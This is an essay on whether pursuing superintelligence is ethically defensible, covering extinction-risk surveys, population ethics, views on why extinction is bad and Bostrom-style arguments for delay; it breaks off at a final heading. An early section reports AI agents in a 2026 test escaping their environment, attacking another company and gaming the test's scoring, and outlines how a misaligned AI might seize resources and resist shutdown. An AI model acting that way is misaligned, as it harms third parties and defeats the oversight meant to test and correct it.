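# Is it ethically defensible to pursue superintelligence, given the risk to humanity and its descendants?

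## Superintelligence, its risks and the terms of population ethics

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every intellectual domain. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at any intellectual task, including designing better machines, so that humanity would never need to invent anything again. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Good attached the condition that the machine stay controllable. Much of the ethical argument about superintelligence concerns whether anyone can meet that condition, and what humanity and its descendants could lose if nobody does.

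Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what its makers or humanity intend. It is hard because developers train a modern system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its goals down, and must then infer from further behaviour what it has learned to pursue. A system can do well in training while pursuing a goal slightly different from the intended one. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test to measure the hacking skill of its AI agents, which left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it.

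It takes a longer argument to show that an agent that cheats could lead to human extinction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference. A capable system with the wrong goal therefore has reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off or retraining it. If it can out-think the people in its way, it may remove them or take control of the resources they need to live, even without hating anyone, as a step towards its goal. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* recounts a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, named some possible means: engineered viruses, devastating cyberattacks, and chaos that a machine could cause "just by talking to people".

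Sceptics doubt this part of the story. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that an attempt would more likely fail than succeed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that nobody can test the claim. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered the practical objection by saying that a much smarter system could trick a human into building and releasing the virus for it. Larsen offered this as a possibility, which leaves open how likely it is.

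An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second can happen without the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people live scattered over the globe, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and a process that wrecked every major institution would need an additional mechanism to kill the survivors. A world in which humans survive but machines hold all the power would also be an existential catastrophe. But it would still contain human descendants whose lives could go well or badly, so an ethical theory may judge it quite differently from extinction.

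By late 2026 several companies were openly pursuing superintelligence. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described it as above all a superintelligence research company, and Meta had named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. The companies have been readier to hint that the goal is near than to define it. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it might open the era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI at human level across most intellectual tasks), according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that the companies' systems would "soon be superhuman", as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,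 called for slower development, and Altman agreed. Researchers in general are less sure that superintelligence is near. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, summarised in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought that it would take a technological breakthrough beyond current methods.

### What researchers say about the odds

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some current and former laboratory staff now put the risk at 10% or well above. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a wider sample of researchers since 2016. It published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using responses from December 2024.

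Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports the results of an AI Impacts survey of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey asked how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording is from the 2023 round, as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical from round to round. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three variants of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator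 Richard Hanania, reports that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less in a survey that matches this one in date and median.

These numbers are a weak measure of the actual danger. Nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences from which to compute a frequency, so every answer is a judgement. Hinton considers 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Grace concedes in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that she sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She still defends the survey for showing that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, which people used to deny.

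The wording of a survey question can change the answers greatly, at least on dates. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts this sensitivity to wording among the general faults of expert surveys. It would therefore be rash to read much into the rise of the median risk from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, especially since different versions of the question already drew medians of 5% or 10% in 2023.

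Who answers the survey also matters. Nine in ten of those invited did not respond, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole sample. Grace cites this as evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers are more likely to respond than calm ones, and it is a good reply.

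The figure 10% comes up oddly often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives it as the median expert's probability, assuming rapid AI progress, of a much smaller disaster, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers and found a median of 10%, though the models' training data probably included the polls. This agreement may reflect the appeal of a round number more than knowledge of the risk. The surveys support the more modest conclusion that many of the people who know the technology best do not regard the danger as negligible, and that they disagree about its size by a factor of 25 or more.

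### Counting people who may never exist

How bad extinction would be depends partly on how one counts people who do not exist yet. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in which people exist or how many.

In this example, a couple with one child, Ana, are deciding whether to have a second, Ben. We score each child's whole life by how well it goes for that child, and a score below zero means the life is not worth living. We leave the parents out of the total. As an only child, Ana would score 80. With a brother, she would score 75 because the children would share their parents' money and attention, and Ben would score 60.

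On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who exist only because of our choice. The sum is 135 with Ben and 80 without him, so the outcome with Ben is better. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and many versions of this view count only people who exist or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the idea behind these versions by saying that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Ana exists anyway, and Ben's arrival lowers her wellbeing by 5 points. If the couple stop at one child, Ben never exists, so stopping isn't bad for him. On these versions, the outcome without Ben is therefore better.

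Both views face serious objections. Ten billion people who each score 80 have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people who each score 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so the second population is better on the total view. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. The objection to the person-affecting view is that it gives the wrong answer if Ben would suffer from birth and score minus 50. If we ignore people who exist only because of our choice, his suffering is no reason against having him, yet almost everyone thinks it is a strong reason. Defenders can count the misery of possible people and not their happiness, but then they have to explain why they treat the two differently.

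The non-identity problem is that choices which change who is born seem to harm none of the people born as a result. Parfit set it out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a community that must choose between depleting its natural resources and conserving them. If it conserves them, everyone's quality of life is 80 for as long as the community lasts. If it depletes them, people's quality of life is 85 for the next two centuries, but their descendants' is 40 for many centuries after that. Depletion looks plainly wrong, and the natural explanation is that it harms those descendants.

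But depletion does not make any of them worse off. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if their parents had conceived a month later, a different person would have been born. A policy that changes how a whole community lives also changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, no one alive under depletion would have existed under conservation. Someone living at a welfare level of 40 has a life worth living, and under conservation that person would not have existed at all, let alone lived at 80.

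Parfit first responded to this problem with a principle for cases in which the same number of people will live either way. It holds that an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This makes depleting resources objectionable even if it harms no particular person. But the principle doesn't apply when the numbers differ, so it doesn't cover extinction, the most extreme such case.

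A decision to build superintelligence, or to hold back, would likewise change who is born. People in the year 2300 might live tolerably under machines that give them no say in anything. They could not complain that the builders had made them worse off, since without the machines other people would be living in their place. If the machines instead kill everyone, there are no descendants to be better or worse off, and the dispute between the total view and the person-affecting view returns, with all of later humanity in Ben's position.

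### Bad outcomes, wrong risks and blame

People who argue about superintelligence often confuse whether the outcome would be bad, whether taking the risk is wrong, and whether those who take it deserve blame. Everyday cases show that these questions can have different answers. If a father drives home drunk with his children in the car and arrives safely, nothing bad has happened, but he did wrong and deserves blame. If a doctor prescribes the treatment best supported by evidence and the patient dies of an allergy that no test could have found, the outcome is terrible, but the doctor acted rightly. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has arguably done the wrong thing, but hardly anyone would blame her.

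Population ethics bears most directly on how bad an outcome is. Judging whether it is wrong to take a risk also requires the probability of the outcome, the benefits, the alternatives, and a view about whether the people exposed have to agree. One common method is to compare expected values, where the expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive comes to 830 million expected deaths, before counting the unborn or the possible gains. Someone who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their agreement will not accept that a large enough gain justifies the risk. People who work in the same field and have the same evidence can also disagree. When AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of development would leave them most optimistic about the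 next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, as Portfolio reports.

Blame also depends on what the people taking the risk believed, what they could have found out, what they wanted, and how much pressure they were under. Two engineers may build the same machine and expose the same people to the same danger, though one puts the risk at one in a million and the other at one in ten. If building it is wrong, both do wrong, but the second has much less of an excuse, unless the first engineer's estimate is so low only because she never looked into the danger.

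## What would be lost if superintelligence killed everyone

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible if a superintelligence killed everyone. They disagree about why, and their answers affect how much risk of it they could accept. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) imagines a machine that improves itself until it thinks millions of times faster than a human brain. Over a week, it kills everyone on Earth by means that nobody understands, then uses the atoms of their bodies for its own ends. Torres is sceptical of such predictions and tells the story only to examine what would be bad about it. Torres assumes, for the sake of argument, that the machine has no moral standing, so humanity leaves no heirs.

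Torres distinguishes two senses of "extinction". Going Extinct is the process by which the last people die, and Being Extinct is the condition that follows, in which there are no people. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead, since a person may dread a painful death with or without also minding the thought of no longer existing. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds more agreement that extinction would be a tragedy than on why it would be one. Everyone now alive will die even if humanity survives, so part of the puzzle is what difference it makes that nobody outlives them.

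Hardly anyone denies that the process of going extinct would be bad, at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The dispute is about the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, this state is neither good nor bad, so extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering involved. On further-loss views, the absence of everything that would have come later makes extinction worse. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity did not exist, though most condemn killing people to bring that about. Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications" and has some sympathy for the other two positions.

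### Three ways for humanity to end

A machine could end humanity violently, with people seeing it coming and many dying in pain. It could kill everyone in the same instant, painlessly and without warning. Or it could persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person would die of old age. The three families of view judge these endings as follows.

| | Violent killing | Painless instant death | Persuasion to have no children |
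|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short | Bad, because of the lives cut short | Not bad, if people choose freely and the last of them do not suffer for it |
| Further loss | Very bad, and the missing future makes it worse, perhaps far worse | Bad for the lives cut short and for the missing future | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | Very bad while it happens, though the empty world is an improvement | Wrong as a killing, though the empty world is an improvement | Good |

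Torres insists that an equivalence theorist can regard the violent ending as an almost unimaginable horror. People feel the difference between three murder victims and four, but not between 1,984,723 war deaths and 1,984,724, so they tend to underrate very large disasters. Dying in an extinction may also be worse than dying in a catastrophe that leaves survivors, because people could not comfort each other, as they do in other hard times, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

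Painless instant death is a harder test for equivalence theory, because nobody suffers. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we no longer exist once we are dead. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him would have to say that it wouldn't be bad if everyone died this way. Torres avoids this by counting premature death as bad in itself. A woman who dies in her sleep at thirty loses decades of life, even if she never knows it. But a further-loss theorist can then ask why those decades count when she won't be there to miss them, if the whole lives of people who are never born do not. The equivalence theorist's best answer is that the woman's life goes worse because it ends at thirty, while someone who is never born has no life that could go better or worse.

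The views differ most on the childless ending. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with an individual's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". An equivalence theorist sees no crime in it, provided that people really choose it. But if a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, its success in persuading people not to have children is little evidence of what they would have chosen without it. People whom it manipulated out of having a family also have a complaint of their own.

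### Parfit's last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater than the difference between peace and 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite. With today's population of 8.3 billion, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the second would kill only 83 million more. But the Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The 83 million survivors of the first war could rebuild it and their descendants could carry it on, while the second war would leave nobody to do so.

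Parfit's conclusion does not depend on the future population being astronomically large. If a happy life that never begins counts for as much as a death, killing the last 1% is the greater loss whenever the survivors would have had more than about 8.1 billion descendants. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, cites a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most respondents disagreed with Parfit. They saw a greater difference between peace and killing 99% of people than between killing 99% and killing everyone. Torres suggests that they were thinking of the immediate harm. If so, the finding doesn't refute Parfit, who was asking people to think about what comes afterwards.

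Parfit's comparison accounts less well for the quality of the future. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract that Queen's University reproduces, objects that the utilitarian account cannot explain why losing a utopia would matter terribly but losing a dystopia would not. As in the Repugnant Conclusion, a vast dystopia may contain more total happiness than a small utopia. According to Torres, the philosopher Nick Beckstead accepts Parfit's reasoning and concluded that, other things being equal, saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future. Many readers will take that conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise.

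### Whether anyone loses by not being born

Jan Narveson argued in the journal *Mind* in 1967 that a duty to promote happiness is always owed to somebody, so we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. If a couple have a child who will be miserable, they have failed that child, but if they decline to have a happy child, there is nobody they have failed. The same reasoning applies to every couple, and Narveson accepted that humanity has no obligation to keep itself going.

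Suppose a superintelligence offers everyone alive a slightly more pleasant life on condition that they have no children, and everyone accepts. All the people who will ever exist are then a little better off, so Narveson's view has the uncomfortable implication that this is an improvement, however good the future they gave up. He could reply that most people want children, or want humanity to continue, and so would not be better off. But the survival of the species would then depend on what the present generation happens to want, which a persuasive machine could change.

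Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from a different moral theory, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a rule, and only because of what it means for them, so nobody can object that the universe would be a poorer place. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count under contractualism. Preventing births does not count because a person who is never created bears no burden and so has no objection.

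In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) look for a way to give possible people an objection to never being created. They consider treating never existing as equivalent to a life that is neither good nor bad, which would make it worse than a happy life. They reject this because almost every rule affects who gets born, so some possible person could object to nearly any rule, and no morality would be left. Instead, they borrow from Parfit's last paper the idea that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. If we created her, she would be glad to be alive, which gives us a reason to do so. If we don't, we fail to benefit her but do not make her worse off.

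The case of a child who would suffer from birth supports the argument. If that child's misery is a reason not to create it, a happy child's happiness could be a reason to create it. But in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), a reply to a companion article by the same two philosophers, Finneron-Burns says the assumption that such benefits exist and matter is unsupported.

Even if she is wrong about that, contractualism does not lead back to Parfit's conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves say that a possible person's claim to a benefit need not equal an existing person's. Losing Parfit's last 1% matters so much only if we add up claims across people. Scanlon's theory instead weighs objections one person at a time, so a trillion weak claims to be born would not together outweigh one living woman's claim not to die.

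### The value of humanity and of its projects

Some philosophers think that Being Extinct would be bad for reasons that don't depend on the people who would never exist. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do. They are, in a phrase that Torres quotes, "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and on Jonas's view morality would disappear with them. He therefore proposed a new categorical rule forbidding actions whose effects would destroy the possibility of such life in the future. He added that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, a principle that applies directly to the pursuit of superintelligence.

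As an absolute rule, though, Jonas's rule forbids too much. Almost any powerful technology carries some tiny chance of ending humanity, and so does refusing a technology that might stop an asteroid or a plague. If Jonas's followers accept a small enough risk, they have to say how small, and his rule doesn't set a threshold. It is also unclear why we should have a duty to ensure that beings with duties exist, since nobody in an empty universe would be failing in a duty.

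Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, which he compares to our reason for preserving a species or a great work of art. Someone who wants tigers to survive need not want as many tigers as possible. Humanity's final value explains why killing the last 1% of people would be worse than killing any other 1%, without treating people as containers for happiness.

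Finneron-Burns asks what has this value. In *‘Humanity’* she points out that philosophers use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement. If it means the biological species, ten thousand survivors would preserve it, and Frick's argument would add nothing to the case against killing everyone else. If it means civilisation or reason, its survival may require many more people, or perhaps no biological people at all. Frick's view also does not settle how much the living must give up for humanity's sake. In the childless ending, it gives people some reason to have children, but hardly enough to justify compelling anyone to.

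Samuel Scheffler argued that people alive now rely on there being later generations more than they realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asked readers to suppose that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought that many would lose their motivation for much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that will produce a cure only after everyone has died, and a composer adding to a tradition would know that it was about to end. Scheffler also thought that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so someone who values friendship, singing or jokes has reason to be dismayed at a world without them.

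The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that many of these things would keep their value, because people could still enjoy music and each other's company while knowing the asteroid was coming. People also know that humanity will end eventually, and few find their work pointless because of it. So Scheffler's claim is best read as being about projects that need decades or centuries. In the childless ending, the last generations would live with the loss of those projects, so even an equivalence theorist might not regard that ending as harmless. If everyone dies without warning, nobody has time to despair, but a researcher's thirty-year search for a cure still fails, whether or not she ever learns of it.

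### The case for an empty world

David Benatar's argument for extinction in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage and no drawback, while existing has both. Benatar concluded that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if humanity died out.

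This reasoning implies that eighty happy years with a single pinprick would be worse than never having lived, which is very hard to believe. The asymmetry itself is also open to doubt, because if the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody for whom it is good, it is unclear why the absence of pleasure can't be bad in the same way. Benatar replied that the asymmetry explains judgements most people accept, such as that we have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable but no duty to have one who would be happy. But Narveson explains the same judgements without claiming that the absence of pain in an empty world is good. On his account, an empty world is neither better nor worse for people who never exist.

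Other pro-extinctionists argue from how bad the world happens to be. Torres points out, for example, that about 735 million people are malnourished, some 50 million live in modern slavery and 280 million suffer from depression. Torres finds this pessimism persuasive, partly from a belief that suffering counts for more than happiness. But these figures leave out whatever is good in the same lives, and they give at least as much reason to relieve the suffering as to end the species. Radical environmentalists also cite the damage people do to other living things.

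Hardly any arguments for human extinction support building a machine that kills everyone. Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by dying out, and he rejects killing. He even thinks it might be justified to have some more children so that the population declines gradually, because the last generation might be wretched. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has the motto "May we live long and die out". The Gaia Liberation Front, which advocates wiping out humanity with engineered pathogens, is a rare exception. Most pro-extinctionists would have the same objection as anyone else to a company that took a serious risk of killing everyone.

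### Objections that do not need future people

Even if people who do not yet exist count for nothing, a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill 8.3 billion people, most of whom have decades left. If it killed them slowly, it would also put them through terror and grief. It would wreck the projects that people had built their lives around, and parents would lose the children they already have. Its builders would have imposed the risk on people who never agreed to it. An equivalence theorist can make all of these objections.

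Other objections assume that Being Extinct is bad in itself. Without that assumption, nobody can claim that killing everyone is different in kind from killing 99%, or that a free and contented decision to have no children would be a catastrophe. These claims need not depend on the interests of future people. Jonas and Frick argue that humanity should continue for the sake of morality or of humanity itself, so refuting the total view would not refute their arguments.

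Counting future people matters most when the risk is small. Imagine a machine that would save 10 million lives and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If only the present population counts, the expected loss is 83,000 lives, far fewer than the machine would save. If extinction would also prevent a thousand times as many future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, the expected loss is about 83 million, far more than the machine would save. When the risk is 10%, the expected deaths among the living alone are so many that only an enormous benefit to existing people could offset them, such as a cure for most of the diseases that would otherwise kill them. That trade is conceivable if future people are ignored, because only the living would then stand to gain or lose.

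### Where the non-identity problem arises

The non-identity problem arises when a choice seems to harm nobody because it changes who is born. It does not excuse risking the lives of people who are already alive. A woman who is thirty today exists whether or not a company builds superintelligence. If the superintelligence kills her next year, she is worse off than if the company had not built it.

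The problem does arise if the machine spares humanity but leaves it with a bad but livable future, in which people in 2300 live at a welfare level of 40, whereas different people would have lived at 80 otherwise. Torres's classification does not help in this case, because humanity has not gone extinct.

The non-identity problem can arise even when a superintelligence kills people, if it does so long after it was built. Suppose a company builds one now, and it behaves well for a century before killing everyone. Almost all of the victims will have been born after the decision to build it, and many would never have existed without that decision. The killing is bad for these people, because they would have lived longer if the machine had kept behaving well. But if their lives were worth living, they cannot say that the decision to build it left them worse off overall. They would need a different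 complaint, for example that nobody may set a deadly trap for people, whoever they turn out to be. Most people would make that complaint about someone who buried a bomb with a hundred-year timer, even if burying it had changed who was born.

Parfit's last paper contains a more general remedy, the Wide Person-Affecting Principle. It holds that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the alternative would have benefited different people. The future at 40 is worse by this standard, because people would have benefited more in the alternative. But if existence can be a benefit, as Beard and Kaczmarek argue, the same principle also counts against extinction, which gives future people nothing. Anyone who wants to condemn the bad but livable future and still ignore the people who would never exist because of extinction therefore needs a narrower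 principle, such as Parfit's earlier one for cases in which the same number of people will live either way.

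## Future generations as a reason to put safety before speed

If the lives that extinction would prevent matter morally, their potential number matters too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave estimates in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper that begins with a case for rapid technological progress but concludes in favor of caution. It helped inspire longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

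### The lives lost each second

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. If humanity settles other star systems a century later than it could have, the energy from that century is gone, and the lives it could have supported never happen. To estimate how many lives delay prevents, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes that it has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. At a century per life, each century of delay would prevent 10²³ lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

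Bostrom's higher estimate includes people who would exist as computer simulations. He supposes that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ minds, and the loss comes to roughly 10²⁹ lives a second. Nobody has built anything like this computer, and the estimate matters only if simulated people would be conscious. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

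He also assumes these lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think life today usually is, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably provide decent conditions. The assumption is more plausible for people who govern themselves than for people whose rulers, human or machine, do not care about them.

On the total view, these figures seem to make speed a moral requirement. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add over a thousand times as many lives as there are people alive today. An AI company could therefore argue that a month of safety tests is a moral disaster if superintelligence is the quickest way to settle space.

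### Why the total view favours safety

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of a future lasting a billion years, all equally good. The expected value is 900 million good years. Raising the chance to 91% adds 10 million. A delay would have to use up about 11 million years of the future to cancel that gain, since 91% of 989 million is 900 million. This is why Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future is longer than a billion years, the same reduction would be worth an even longer delay.

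A ten-year pause in AI development would sacrifice one hundred-millionth of this future. On the total view, the pause would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by as little as a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should make minimising existential risk their overriding aim.

His reasoning supports a long pause in building superintelligence, but it counts against a permanent ban unless humanity could reach the stars some other way. If people stayed on Earth for ever because they were afraid of their machines, nearly all the lives in his estimates would never exist, and that would also be an existential catastrophe.

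Bostrom's argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up the good in people's lives and does not count later lives for much less. He thinks some discounting of the future is compatible with it, but a constant discount rate of the kind economists use is not. At 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for almost nothing, and raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay rather than ten million. Many philosophers reject such a rate as a moral principle, since it is hard to see why someone's happiness should matter less merely because it comes later.

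### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's comparison shows that almost any useful delay is worth the lost time. But humanity could die out from some other cause before it builds superintelligence. Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy advanced AI compares this risk with the risk from AI, assuming that superintelligence either destroys humanity soon after its release or makes it permanently safe. Under that assumption, humanity maximises its chance of survival by waiting as long as another year's delay reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in risk from everything else.

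Suppose, using invented numbers, that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and that the risk from AI is 50% if humanity builds it now but falls by a tenth with each year of safety research. If humanity waits T years, its chance of surviving the wait is 0.999ᵀ, and the chance that the AI then goes well is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ᵀ. The overall chance of survival is the product of the two.

| Years of waiting | Risk from AI on release | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance of survival |
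|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 99.0% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| 38 | 0.9% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Let *r* be the risk from AI if it is built in a given year. Waiting one more year multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by 0.999 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 1 − *r* to 1 − 0.9*r*. Waiting is better if 0.999 × (1 − 0.9*r*) is greater than 1 − *r*, which is true when *r* is above 0.99%. The risk is 1.01% after 37 years and 0.91% after 38, so humanity should build in year 38. The threshold is close to 1% because waiting a year removes a tenth of the AI risk, and a tenth of 1% is 0.1 percentage points, the same as the yearly background risk.

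The first 20 years of delay raise the chance of survival by 42 percentage points, and the next 18 by only about 3. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might well stop after 20 years, because many of those people will die while waiting. On the total view, the last 3 points would justify a delay of tens of millions of years, so they easily justify another 18.

The answer depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best choice is to wait 17 years and accept an AI risk of about 8%. If safety research cuts the AI risk by only 1% a year, the best choice is to wait about 170 years and accept a risk of about 9%. If research stalls with the AI risk at 5%, humanity should build at once, since further waiting achieves nothing. So the model does not support the idea that the total view allows only tiny risks.

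The background risk is also hard to know. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters such as asteroid strikes have a less than 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. If these were the only other danger, and AI risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the rule would mean waiting about a century, until the risk from AI was roughly 1 in 90,000. A developer who wants to build sooner has to argue that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers are serious, and that superintelligence would largely remove them.

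### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) how much future people can change the calculation. If a new AI model has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is already a lot for one product. A more modest estimate of the future by Bostrom assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, and that a billion people at a time live for a century each over a billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives. If human extinction would prevent all of them, the same one in a million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the whole present population.

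Häggström is uneasy about such calculations. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can imply trillions of expected deaths, and Häggström thinks that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. Anyone who took the calculation literally would therefore have to stay at home. The difficulty goes back to Blaise Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. A stranger could use the same reasoning to demand your wallet, promising to create 10⁴⁰ happy people in return. You would be almost certain that he was lying, but he could always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt.

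Decision theorists have not agreed on a solution. Ignoring every probability below some threshold blocks the stranger's trick, but it also lets a company ignore a serious risk by dividing it into many steps that each fall below the threshold. Capping how much value an outcome can have avoids this, but it means that once there are enough people, additional people count for almost nothing.

This is a serious objection to Bostrom's statement that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing, but a much weaker defence of building superintelligence soon. A one in ten risk is not tiny, and Häggström himself judges the current danger to be in double-digit percentages. A company or government might also shift the risk by whole percentage points with its decision, unlike an individual donor, whose contribution is unlikely to make any difference.

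Häggström now considers longtermism "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the people he wants to persuade already have reason to fear for themselves and their families. That is sound advice for a campaign, but future generations still matter when deciding, for example, whether to wait until a risk of 6% has fallen to 1%.

### Whether survivors would have a long future

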